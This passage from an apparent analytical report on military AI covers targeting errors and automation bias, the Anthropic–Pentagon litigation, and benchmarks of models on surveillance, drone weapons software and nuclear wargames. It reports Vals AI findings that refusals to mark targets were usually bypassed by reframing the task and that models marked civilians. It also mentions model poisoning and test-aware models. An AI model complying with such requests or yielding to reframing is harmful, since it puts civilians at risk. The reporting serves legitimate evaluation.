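Faster targeting also increases the number of such errors. If one entry in 100 is out of date and nobody checks, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one wrong site a day on average, or ten if it strikes 1,000.

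The same technology could reduce the problem. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Such a check might well have caught the Minab school, which was easy to find online. It would be less useful for a recently opened clinic, and it would help only if someone had time to review the warnings. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, staff would have 50 extra cases to check.

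### Deference to the machine

Psychologists have measured automation bias in experiments. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students using it missed the problem more often than students working without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, many students followed it even though it contradicted gauges they knew were accurate.

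In a study closer to targeting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training might therefore help, although a short course could conceivably make things worse by teaching people just enough to make them overconfident.

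Neither experiment used trained targeting staff, and participants' mistakes could not kill anyone. The reports of Israeli analysts' hurried approvals in Gaza are closer to real conditions but much less controlled. The Pentagon could run a better test by slipping known errors, such as a school labelled as a barracks, into training exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. Without something like this, a low rejection rate could mean either that the recommendations are excellent or that nobody reads them.

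In the Minab case, the officers apparently deferred to the DIA's label, an old habit in intelligence work that does not require AI. The logs and the record of the human review might show whether a machine recommendation strengthened their trust in the label.

### Less time for review

The campaign's pace is the usual evidence of haste. But the first day's average of one target every 86 seconds would be the time for each check only if a single reviewer had handled every target in turn. The average time available for each target is:

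time per target = number of teams × hours worked ÷ number of targets

Fifty teams working around the clock would have 72 minutes for each of 1,000 targets in one day (50 × 24 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 hours). If staff had vetted 800 of the targets before the war, the teams would have six hours for each of the remaining 200.

The same calculation can also suggest haste. If every target needed a lawyer's approval and only ten lawyers were on duty, each lawyer would have had about 14 minutes per target, however many analysts there were. The stage with the fewest people limits the time available for each target, so the number of strikes cannot prove haste without staffing figures for each stage.

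The first day's pace may be the wrong thing to measure in the Minab case. The school was a fixed building, and missiles hit it on the first morning, so planners must have chosen the site before the campaign reached full pace. Any rush that mattered probably happened while they were preparing the target list. The label had also been wrong for about ten years without anyone checking it.

An article in Just Security raises the question of whether officers reassessed the site after the first missile hit or had programmed the later strikes in advance. A pause between missiles to look at new images might have saved some of the children who survived the first explosion.

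### Organisations or software

According to an article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, the problem is the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for choosing targets, not whether AI was part of it. The article argues that the Pentagon already has the tools to use AI responsibly if it commits to doing so. Two earlier strikes that did not involve a language model give this view some support. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. In March 2017 the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed a school in Mansourah, Syria, that was housing displaced families, and killed dozens of civilians. The coalition either did not try to identify civilians in the area or failed to protect them, according to GCPEA, a group that campaigns against attacks on education.

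The cases show that this kind of mistake can happen without AI, but they do not rule out that AI affects how often it happens. Software affects how many targets reach a reviewer, which ones come first and how reliable they look, so it is part of the decision process that Lawfare criticises. A review procedure that works for 100 targets a day may fail at 1,000, and a commander who buys the faster system without adding reviewers makes an organisational mistake that the software made possible.

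The organisational view is stronger on responsibility, because only people can be court-martialled. Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law that can rest on negligence, a more realistic charge than a war crime. Prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular person, which will be difficult if the mistake passed from the DIA to Central Command and through Maven, with people at each stage assuming that someone earlier had checked.

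## What have the courts decided about limits on military use?

American courts have not ruled on whether the armed forces may use AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Two courts have ruled on how the government treated Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for either purpose, and they disagree. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The rulings concern two designations that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made under different statutes, so one designation can remain in force even if the other is struck down.

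### How the dispute began

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the two limits, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, those terms also allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then its July 2025 contract.

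The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed each other draft wording from December to early March. Both sides also argued their case in public during that time.

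On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", but gave him three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

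Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, while his forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran. The following morning Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

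### The arguments on each side

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because its testing had convinced the company that Claude was not yet reliable enough for that use, and a mistake could kill people. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise.

Amodei objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records, lawfully collect public posts, and then have a model combine them into a file on every resident of a city. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not prevent that. Anthropic also said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

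The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the commanders under them should make decisions about military operations, because they answer for those operations and a software company does not. The limits are also unclear in borderline cases. Nobody has settled how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being "fully autonomous", so a supplier that insists on this limit may end up interpreting it during a war. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, an officer under missile attack might have to wait for the company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but someone would still have to grant exceptions to that policy.

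The government also worried that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into Claude to reflect the company's own morality, and that these could endanger troops or civilians, according to Lawfare's coverage of a hearing in July. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. Joel Thayer is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government.

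The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was less about any planned operation than about who decides how the military may use Claude. The Pentagon's position is a good reason to buy from another company, but it much less obviously justifies calling Anthropic a security risk, which was the question before the courts.

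### The two statutes

Congress feared that foreign powers would tamper with military technology in a global supply chain, so in 2010 it passed the law that became 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader and comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Technology for national security systems, such as intelligence, command and weapons systems | An agency's information technology in general |
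| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | Not required in advance | Required, with 30 days to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Notice to Congress | Required | Required |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |

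Both definitions include sabotage and the malicious introduction of an "unwanted function". Section 3252 also covers any other way to "subvert" a system, and § 4713 any other way to "manipulate" a product. A company that quietly changed its model to follow its own ethics might be manipulating it without being an adversary, so § 4713's wording supports the Pentagon's argument better.

The routes to court also differ. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit after receiving notice of an exclusion under § 4713. Section 3252 appears to bar court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision, although Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar. In this case, the government filed its whole record on the public docket. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9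 March.

### The California injunction of 26 March

Lin first issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court reaches a final judgment. The injunction barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order and suspended Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the § 3252 designation.

The injunction put everyone back where they had been on the morning of 27 February, before Trump's announcement. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

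In the same case, the government had to say how far the § 3252 designation reached, and it described a much narrower scope than Hegseth had threatened in his post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, the Justice Department told the court that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project. It said defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

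### The refusal of a stay on 8 April

Anthropic had meanwhile asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly because they accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

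After Anthropic's victory in California, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the refusal meant that contractors still could not use it on defence contracts. The refusal was not a ruling that the designation was lawful. Henderson, who took part in the refusal, dissented when the court later upheld the designation.

### The retaliation ruling of 27 August

Lin gave her final judgment on the day Trump's six-month phase-out would have ended. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, and the free speech claim has attracted the most attention.

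To prove First Amendment retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. Lin held that Amodei's essays, interviews and statements were protected even though they concerned a contract under negotiation, because the proper limits on military AI are a matter of public concern.

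The evidence of motive came largely from the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth also acted the day after Amodei's public refusal.

The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that it acted against Anthropic only when he rejected its terms. The timing does support that argument, but Lin had two answers. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without calling them a security risk. Its lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract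 said, so signing it would not have removed the supposed danger.

The breadth of the punishment also counted against the government. Fear of sabotaged military software hardly explains why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude. Nor does it explain why a company that sells boots to the army should stop buying Anthropic's services for its payroll department, as Hegseth's post seemed to require. The government's lawyers conceded that he had no statutory authority to require this of contractors.

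#### Could Anthropic sabotage Claude?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change by itself, and updating it requires replacing it with a new one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it.

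The government's lawyers then changed their argument, saying the real danger was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests new versions and decides when to install them, and that nobody had given a concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage.

Her point about testing is weaker than the rest, because no test can cover every situation and some models can tell when they are being tested, so testing might miss a well-hidden fault. But the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, much of which, according to the record, was tied to the company's public statements.

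#### The other grounds

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued, and an earlier chance to respond might have cleared up the mistake about remote access. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That court held that the Pentagon should normally have given Hesai notice and a chance to reply.

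She read § 3252 as covering covert acts, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, and he did not discuss them in his six identical notices to congressional committees. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

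Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The court also excluded some agencies from part or all of the judgment because they had taken only interim steps or no action. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision of 25 September

Anthropic made much the same argument to the D.C. Circuit. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company argued that § 4713 exists to stop deliberate sabotage by "hostile, anti-American actors", and that Hegseth had skipped the required procedure without a real emergency. It also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its contractors. At the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lead lawyer said the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can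 Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. They held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat continuing to integrate Claude into its systems as a national security risk covered by the law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The risk they accepted seems to have been that Anthropic could influence its own models.

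Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing, she called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. The majority's reading has its widest consequences on this point, because every company that trains a model can influence it. If that ability is enough to meet the definition, the Pentagon could designate any AI supplier it came to distrust. The majority could reply that other suppliers have not given the Pentagon cause for distrust, but that makes it important what counts as cause. Anthropic mostly refused a contract term and explained why in public.

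The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Lin applied a law about adversaries, and she also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that the D.C. Circuit did not have to consider. But the courts also differed on the First Amendment, which applies equally in both cases. Lin found that the § 3252 designation was retaliation, while Katsas and Rao found no constitutional violation in a designation that Hegseth made on the same day after the same quarrel. The main difference seems to be how much each court trusted the Pentagon's judgement about security. Lin looked for evidence that the stated fear was genuine, and the D.C. Circuit majority left more of that assessment to Hegseth.

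Lin's approach is more persuasive on the government's motive, given what Trump, Hegseth and Michael wrote at the time. The D.C. Circuit's approach is easier to defend on the role of courts, since judges are badly placed to decide which software is safe to use in a war. But the Pentagon kept negotiating to use the same software after designating its maker, which weakens that argument.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, with no decision on the request. Appeals courts grant few such requests, but if this one is denied, Anthropic could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Supreme Court would be more likely to take up the issue if the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin on the constitutional question, because two appeals courts would then disagree.

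### What the rulings change in practice

The rulings affect the Pentagon, civilian agencies and contractors differently.

| Ruling | Pentagon | Other agencies | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 26 March | Could not enforce the § 3252 designation or the boycott, but could change supplier | Could not carry out Trump's ban, but could make their own lawful choices | Could deal with Anthropic again, subject to § 4713 |
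| D.C. Circuit, 8 April | Could keep excluding Claude under § 4713 | No direct effect | Could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts |
| California, 27 August | § 3252 designation and boycott unlawful, but it may still end contracts lawfully | Trump's ban unlawful as grounds for dropping Claude | Boycott unlawful |
| D.C. Circuit, 25 September | May keep excluding Claude under § 4713 | No direct effect | Still may not use Claude for Pentagon work |

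The Pentagon therefore got most of what it wanted in the military supply chain, and by early October it had reportedly stopped using Anthropic's tools. Anthropic gained mainly elsewhere, because Lin's rulings protected its sales to civilian agencies and to companies that also work for the military. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

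Contractors have the least certainty. The Justice Department's assurances about ordinary licences and software tools concerned § 3252 and may not apply to § 4713. If a defence company has one team building a military radio and another designing a civilian one, the ban covers Claude only on the first project, but the teams may share code. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. For some companies that may be cheaper than proving where Claude was used, so the designation can cause Anthropic to lose business that the government has no power to forbid.

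The trade association CCIA supported Anthropic in court. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), it objects that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

### What the courts did not decide

Neither court decided whether mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons would be lawful. The Pentagon asked for lawful uses only, so a judge could rule on the designations without deciding which uses are lawful. The courts also did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough for either purpose. In recounting the negotiations, Lin recorded Anthropic's belief that it is not, but she made no finding of her own.

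The rulings also left open how far a supplier may limit military use by contract. Nobody argued that Anthropic could force the Pentagon to buy Claude on the company's terms, or asked a court to strike out the limits in the earlier agreements. Like other contract terms, such limits are presumably binding if the government signs them, but no one has tested that in a case about military AI. Anthropic would also have had trouble proving a breach, because it could not see how the military used its model. The rulings therefore do not settle whether the Pentagon kept to the limits in Venezuela or Iran.

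Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether the government can compel an AI company to supply a model without its usual restrictions. An order to hand over an existing model would resemble an ordinary forced sale, but an order to retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests would raise harder questions, including whether the government was compelling the company to express something it rejects.

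The September decision still weakens suppliers' bargaining position while it stands. A company may refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it now risks being excluded from other companies' defence contracts as well as its own. An AI company that sells to many defence contractors could lose far more from that than from a single cancelled contract.

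## How well do current models perform targeting and weapons-engineering tasks?

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons partly because it thought the model was too unreliable, and the courts did not decide whether that was true. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) has since provided the most detailed public measurements of related skills, including finding people from what they post online and writing software for armed drones. It tested four Claude models and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are the stronger Claude models, and Sonnet 5 is the weakest. The paper reports no results for OpenAI's or Google's models.

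### Linking accounts

Many people who use several accounts under different names are hard to trace only because the search would take an analyst too long. To test whether models remove that obstacle, Anthropic generated social media posts for fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata and set 200 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and then separate people of interest to an investigator from their associates and from bystanders.

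Mythos Preview did best at both linking accounts and sorting people into categories. Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the leading Claude models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the posts contained more irrelevant material and the people covered their tracks better. It matched Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at sorting people into categories.

The typical task contained about 37,000 words. A person would need about 2.5 hours just to read them, while Mythos Preview delivered its full assessment in about 11 minutes. But the invented posts were repetitive and sometimes unnatural, and Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models, not as an estimate of how well the models would do on real people.

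In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could name 338 real users of the forum Hacker News after direct identifiers were removed. All of the users had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link their LinkedIn page are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay hidden, so the success rate is likely to be lower for a dissident or a spy. In a harder test, on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agent identified nine, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, so the study is only a partly independent check.

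When the agent named the person behind a Hacker News account, it named the wrong person about one time in ten. An analyst can use these names as leads, but a police force or army that acted on them without checking would regularly go after people who had nothing to do with the accounts.

### Locating photographs and writers

Anthropic next asked models where 6,000 photographs from the website Flickr had been taken, without location data, image search or other tools. Half of Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 km of the correct location, and 23.7% were within 1 km. The median error was 47 km for Mythos 5 and 181 km for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had nearly the same median error, at 384 and 385 km, but Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the photographs within 1 km, compared with 9.9% for Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 also seems to have been badly wrong more often.

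The human comparison comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Street View scene. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km. But the players saw different pictures and could move around the scene, while the models got one still image. Anthropic had also removed photographs that nobody could have located, such as extreme close-ups. The results support the view that the best models are about as good as the best players, and perhaps better, but they don't show that the models are four times better.

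Old public photographs are also a problem because a model may have seen them in training. Anthropic repeated the test with photographs from after the models' training and got a similar spread of results. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a related flaw in the usual academic tests. In four of the five tests examined, most pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that specialised systems learn from or search. A system could therefore succeed by recognising the photographer's habits. When the researchers removed this overlap, one leading system named the right country 47% of the time, down from 73%. Two general-purpose models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, took the top two places on both test sets that the researchers rebuilt. Claude is evidently not the only model with this skill, and older rankings understated the threat that general-purpose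 models pose to privacy.

For text, Anthropic asked models to find the home areas of 1,697 people from a week of each person's Twitter posts, taken from a 2010 collection. The models could use a restricted search tool. Their median errors were similar, ranging from 20.1 km for Mythos Preview to 31.3 km for Sonnet 5, with Kimi K3 at 26.4 km. Always guessing New York City gave an error of 727 km. In a separate check, the models could not place users from their pseudonyms alone, so they had probably not memorised the collection.

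At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic's review of those cases is more informative than the medians:

- 95 people had mentioned a street, a campus building, a named venue or something similar.
- 17 had given themselves away through dialect, local events, sports teams and the like.
- 23 were mostly lucky guesses, because the person happened to live near the centre of the city that the model named.

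A location estimate that is off by 20 or 37 km is too imprecise for aiming a weapon, but it is useful to someone who wants to know which city to search or which of several people with the same name wrote a post. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests resemble monitoring people in large cities much more than tracking a moving target on a battlefield. The tests are therefore better evidence about surveillance than about air strikes.

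### Software for armed drones

The weapons tests took place entirely in simulation. Each model received a written brief, wrote flight software for a small drone and revised it based on the results of test flights. It had no internet access or human help, and was allowed 12 flights in most tests and 15 in the payload test.

In the first task, the drone had to fly into a vehicle that was already marked in its opening camera image. The easiest target was a parked vehicle in bright colours. Opus 5 did best, hitting it on 80% of launches, while Mythos Preview managed 70% and Mythos 5 managed 53%. The hit rate was only 15% for Kimi K3 and 5% for Sonnet 5. When the vehicle moved at road speed, Opus 5's hit rate fell to 47% and Mythos Preview's to 20%. When the vehicle had drab colours, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive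 action or stood among decoys.

Opus 5 hit the target in 20% of its 540 launches across all nine settings, or about 108 times. Roughly 48 of those hits came from the easiest setting, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation. The scores also include early launches, when a model was still finding its mistakes, so the finished software was probably better than the hit rate suggests. Each model had only five separate trials per setting, and all 12 launches in a trial depended on the same evolving software. Chance could therefore easily explain the gap between 70% and 53%, but not the one between 80% and 5%.

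Dropping a payload was easier. In almost every flight, the typical drop by Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed within five metres of a still target, and even Sonnet 5 achieved this in 92% of flights. Against a slowly moving target, Mythos Preview scored 77% and Opus 5 scored 76%. In gusting wind, Opus 5 scored 28% and no other model scored above 7%.

The last task was to reach a destination when the GPS signal might be missing or false. With an accurate signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 got about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination, and the two Mythos models typically ended just under 30 metres away. All the models did badly when a false signal drifted slowly, and none completed the hardest route. Jamming and false signals, which both sides use in the war in Ukraine, would therefore still stop most of what these models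 wrote unaided.

### How far behind is the open-weight model?

Kimi K3's distance from the leading Claude model varies so much between tasks that a single figure for the gap would mislead.

| Task | Best Claude model | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs, median error | 37 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locating photographs, share within 1 km | 23.7% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Locating writers, median error | 20.1 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
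| Hitting a parked, bright vehicle | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Hitting a vehicle at road speed | 47% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Payload within 5 m, still target | Nearly 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Payload within 5 m, slowly moving target | 77% | Missed most | 53% |
| Payload within 5 m, weaving target in gusts | 28% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Flying after losing GPS | About a third within 5 m | Over 100 m off | Over 100 m off |

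The gap is small in text work, including the easier account-linking tasks, and in the simplest drone tasks, but wide when the drone has to chase something or cope with interference. About nine of Kimi K3's 540 launches at vehicles hit, and nearly all of those hits came at the easiest setting.

This pattern suggests that keeping the strongest models closed does more to slow the development of guided weapons than to prevent surveillance. Someone who wants to trace the members of a protest movement can already use a free model nearly as good as the best. The protection against weapons development is probably temporary, since outside researchers were already testing a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by November.

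Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in this comparison, because it sells closed models and the same publication argues for protecting democracies' lead in computer chips. But the publication also reports that Anthropic's own models were the best at weapons tasks, which is not good advertising, and its results for Kimi K3 are not uniformly poor.

### From the simulation to a real drone

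None of these tests measured uplift. That would require a trial comparing engineers who used a model with engineers who used search engines and existing open-source software. Ukrainian drones can already fly the last few hundred metres to a target the operator has marked, so a state with its own engineers would mainly save time by using a model. A group without engineers might gain much more, but it would still need the aircraft, the explosives and somewhere to test them.

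Anthropic describes its results as "a floor rather than a ceiling" because a real user could search the internet, fix the model's simpler mistakes and make as many attempts as they liked. This is a good argument about software quality but a weaker one about hit rates, because the simulated images were much simpler than a real camera's and software that works in a simulator often fails on hardware. Only people who have tried such software on hardware may have good evidence of how well it works there. Anthropic says that real actors have already used Claude successfully for such work, and reports that, with one exception, the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models (Anthropic, 2026). A model that scores low in these tests can therefore still be useful to someone able to correct its mistakes.

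One experiment used a real drone, though for surveillance rather than as a weapon. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, 15 models from three developers tried to write software to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, divided the job into five parts and compared each model with software its staff had written with help from coding agents. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the staff's software on every part except building a three-dimensional model of the office. On the physical drone, it was noticeably better than the staff's software at spotting and following the person, but it could not get from one room to another. In one flight, it steered into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

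Fable 5 reached the comparison standard at least once on four of the five parts, but its average performance reached it on only three. The test was limited, since the drone flew slowly in one office with few people. Even so, the failure shows that a model can be good at most of a job and still be unable to do it, in which case a single improvement could make a large practical difference.

### Will a model mark a civilian as a target?

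Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes tests in which models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, marked targets in drone and satellite images. Refusals were uncommon, and no separate safeguard classifier ever blocked a request. When a model did refuse, the researchers could usually get around it by presenting the task differently. However, models typically refused to make the decision to strike.

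In the drone scenes, which were mostly computer-generated, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. In another task, a model reported whether people were visible at a series of locations, and a simulated strike followed each positive report. GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, although it was shown the aftermath of a strike 20 times.

Vals AI also gave the models real satellite images of Minab, and many of them marked the school that American missiles hit in February. This result can't show what Maven did there, because the models, instructions and data were all different. But it gives less reason to expect that a general-purpose model would have caught the mistake from the image alone.

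Vals AI's results are evidence about whether the models comply with requests for help with targeting and weapons engineering. Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models marked targets or whether a weapon built around them would work. It tested the models without the additional software and human checks of a military system.

Written tests of military judgement are also discouraging. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) put 519 questions based on American rules on the law of war, engagement and ethics to 21 models and found large differences in how well they followed the rules. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on military decisions and found that the open-source ones reasoned much worse when the terrain was complex or one side was much stronger. Neither test involved a fielded system. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that armed forces have adopted language models much faster than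 anyone has tested them in realistic conditions, and the public record supports this.

### Escalation in wargames

Commanders may also ask a model what to do next in a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the options those humans are given. Researchers study this by having models play national leaders.

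In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
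|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The final column covers only three cases. In two of them, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a random "accident" built into the game turned it into all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A more robust finding is that no model ever made a concession, although eight of the available options were concessions, up to complete surrender. The models did sometimes reduce the violence.

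Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Only some scenarios had time limits, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found the same effect in a much simpler game. When players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war, compared with 65% of the baseline games. Game theory predicts this, because players have no reason to protect a relationship that is about to end. Letting the players communicate made war less common.

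Models also differed widely in that study. GPT-5 ended up at war in 96.3% of its games, and Anthropic's Sonnet in 32.5% (26 of 80). Sonnet went to war in all 20 of its games with a known end but in only 6 of the 60 games in other conditions, so a model that is mostly peaceful in one set-up can be the opposite in another.

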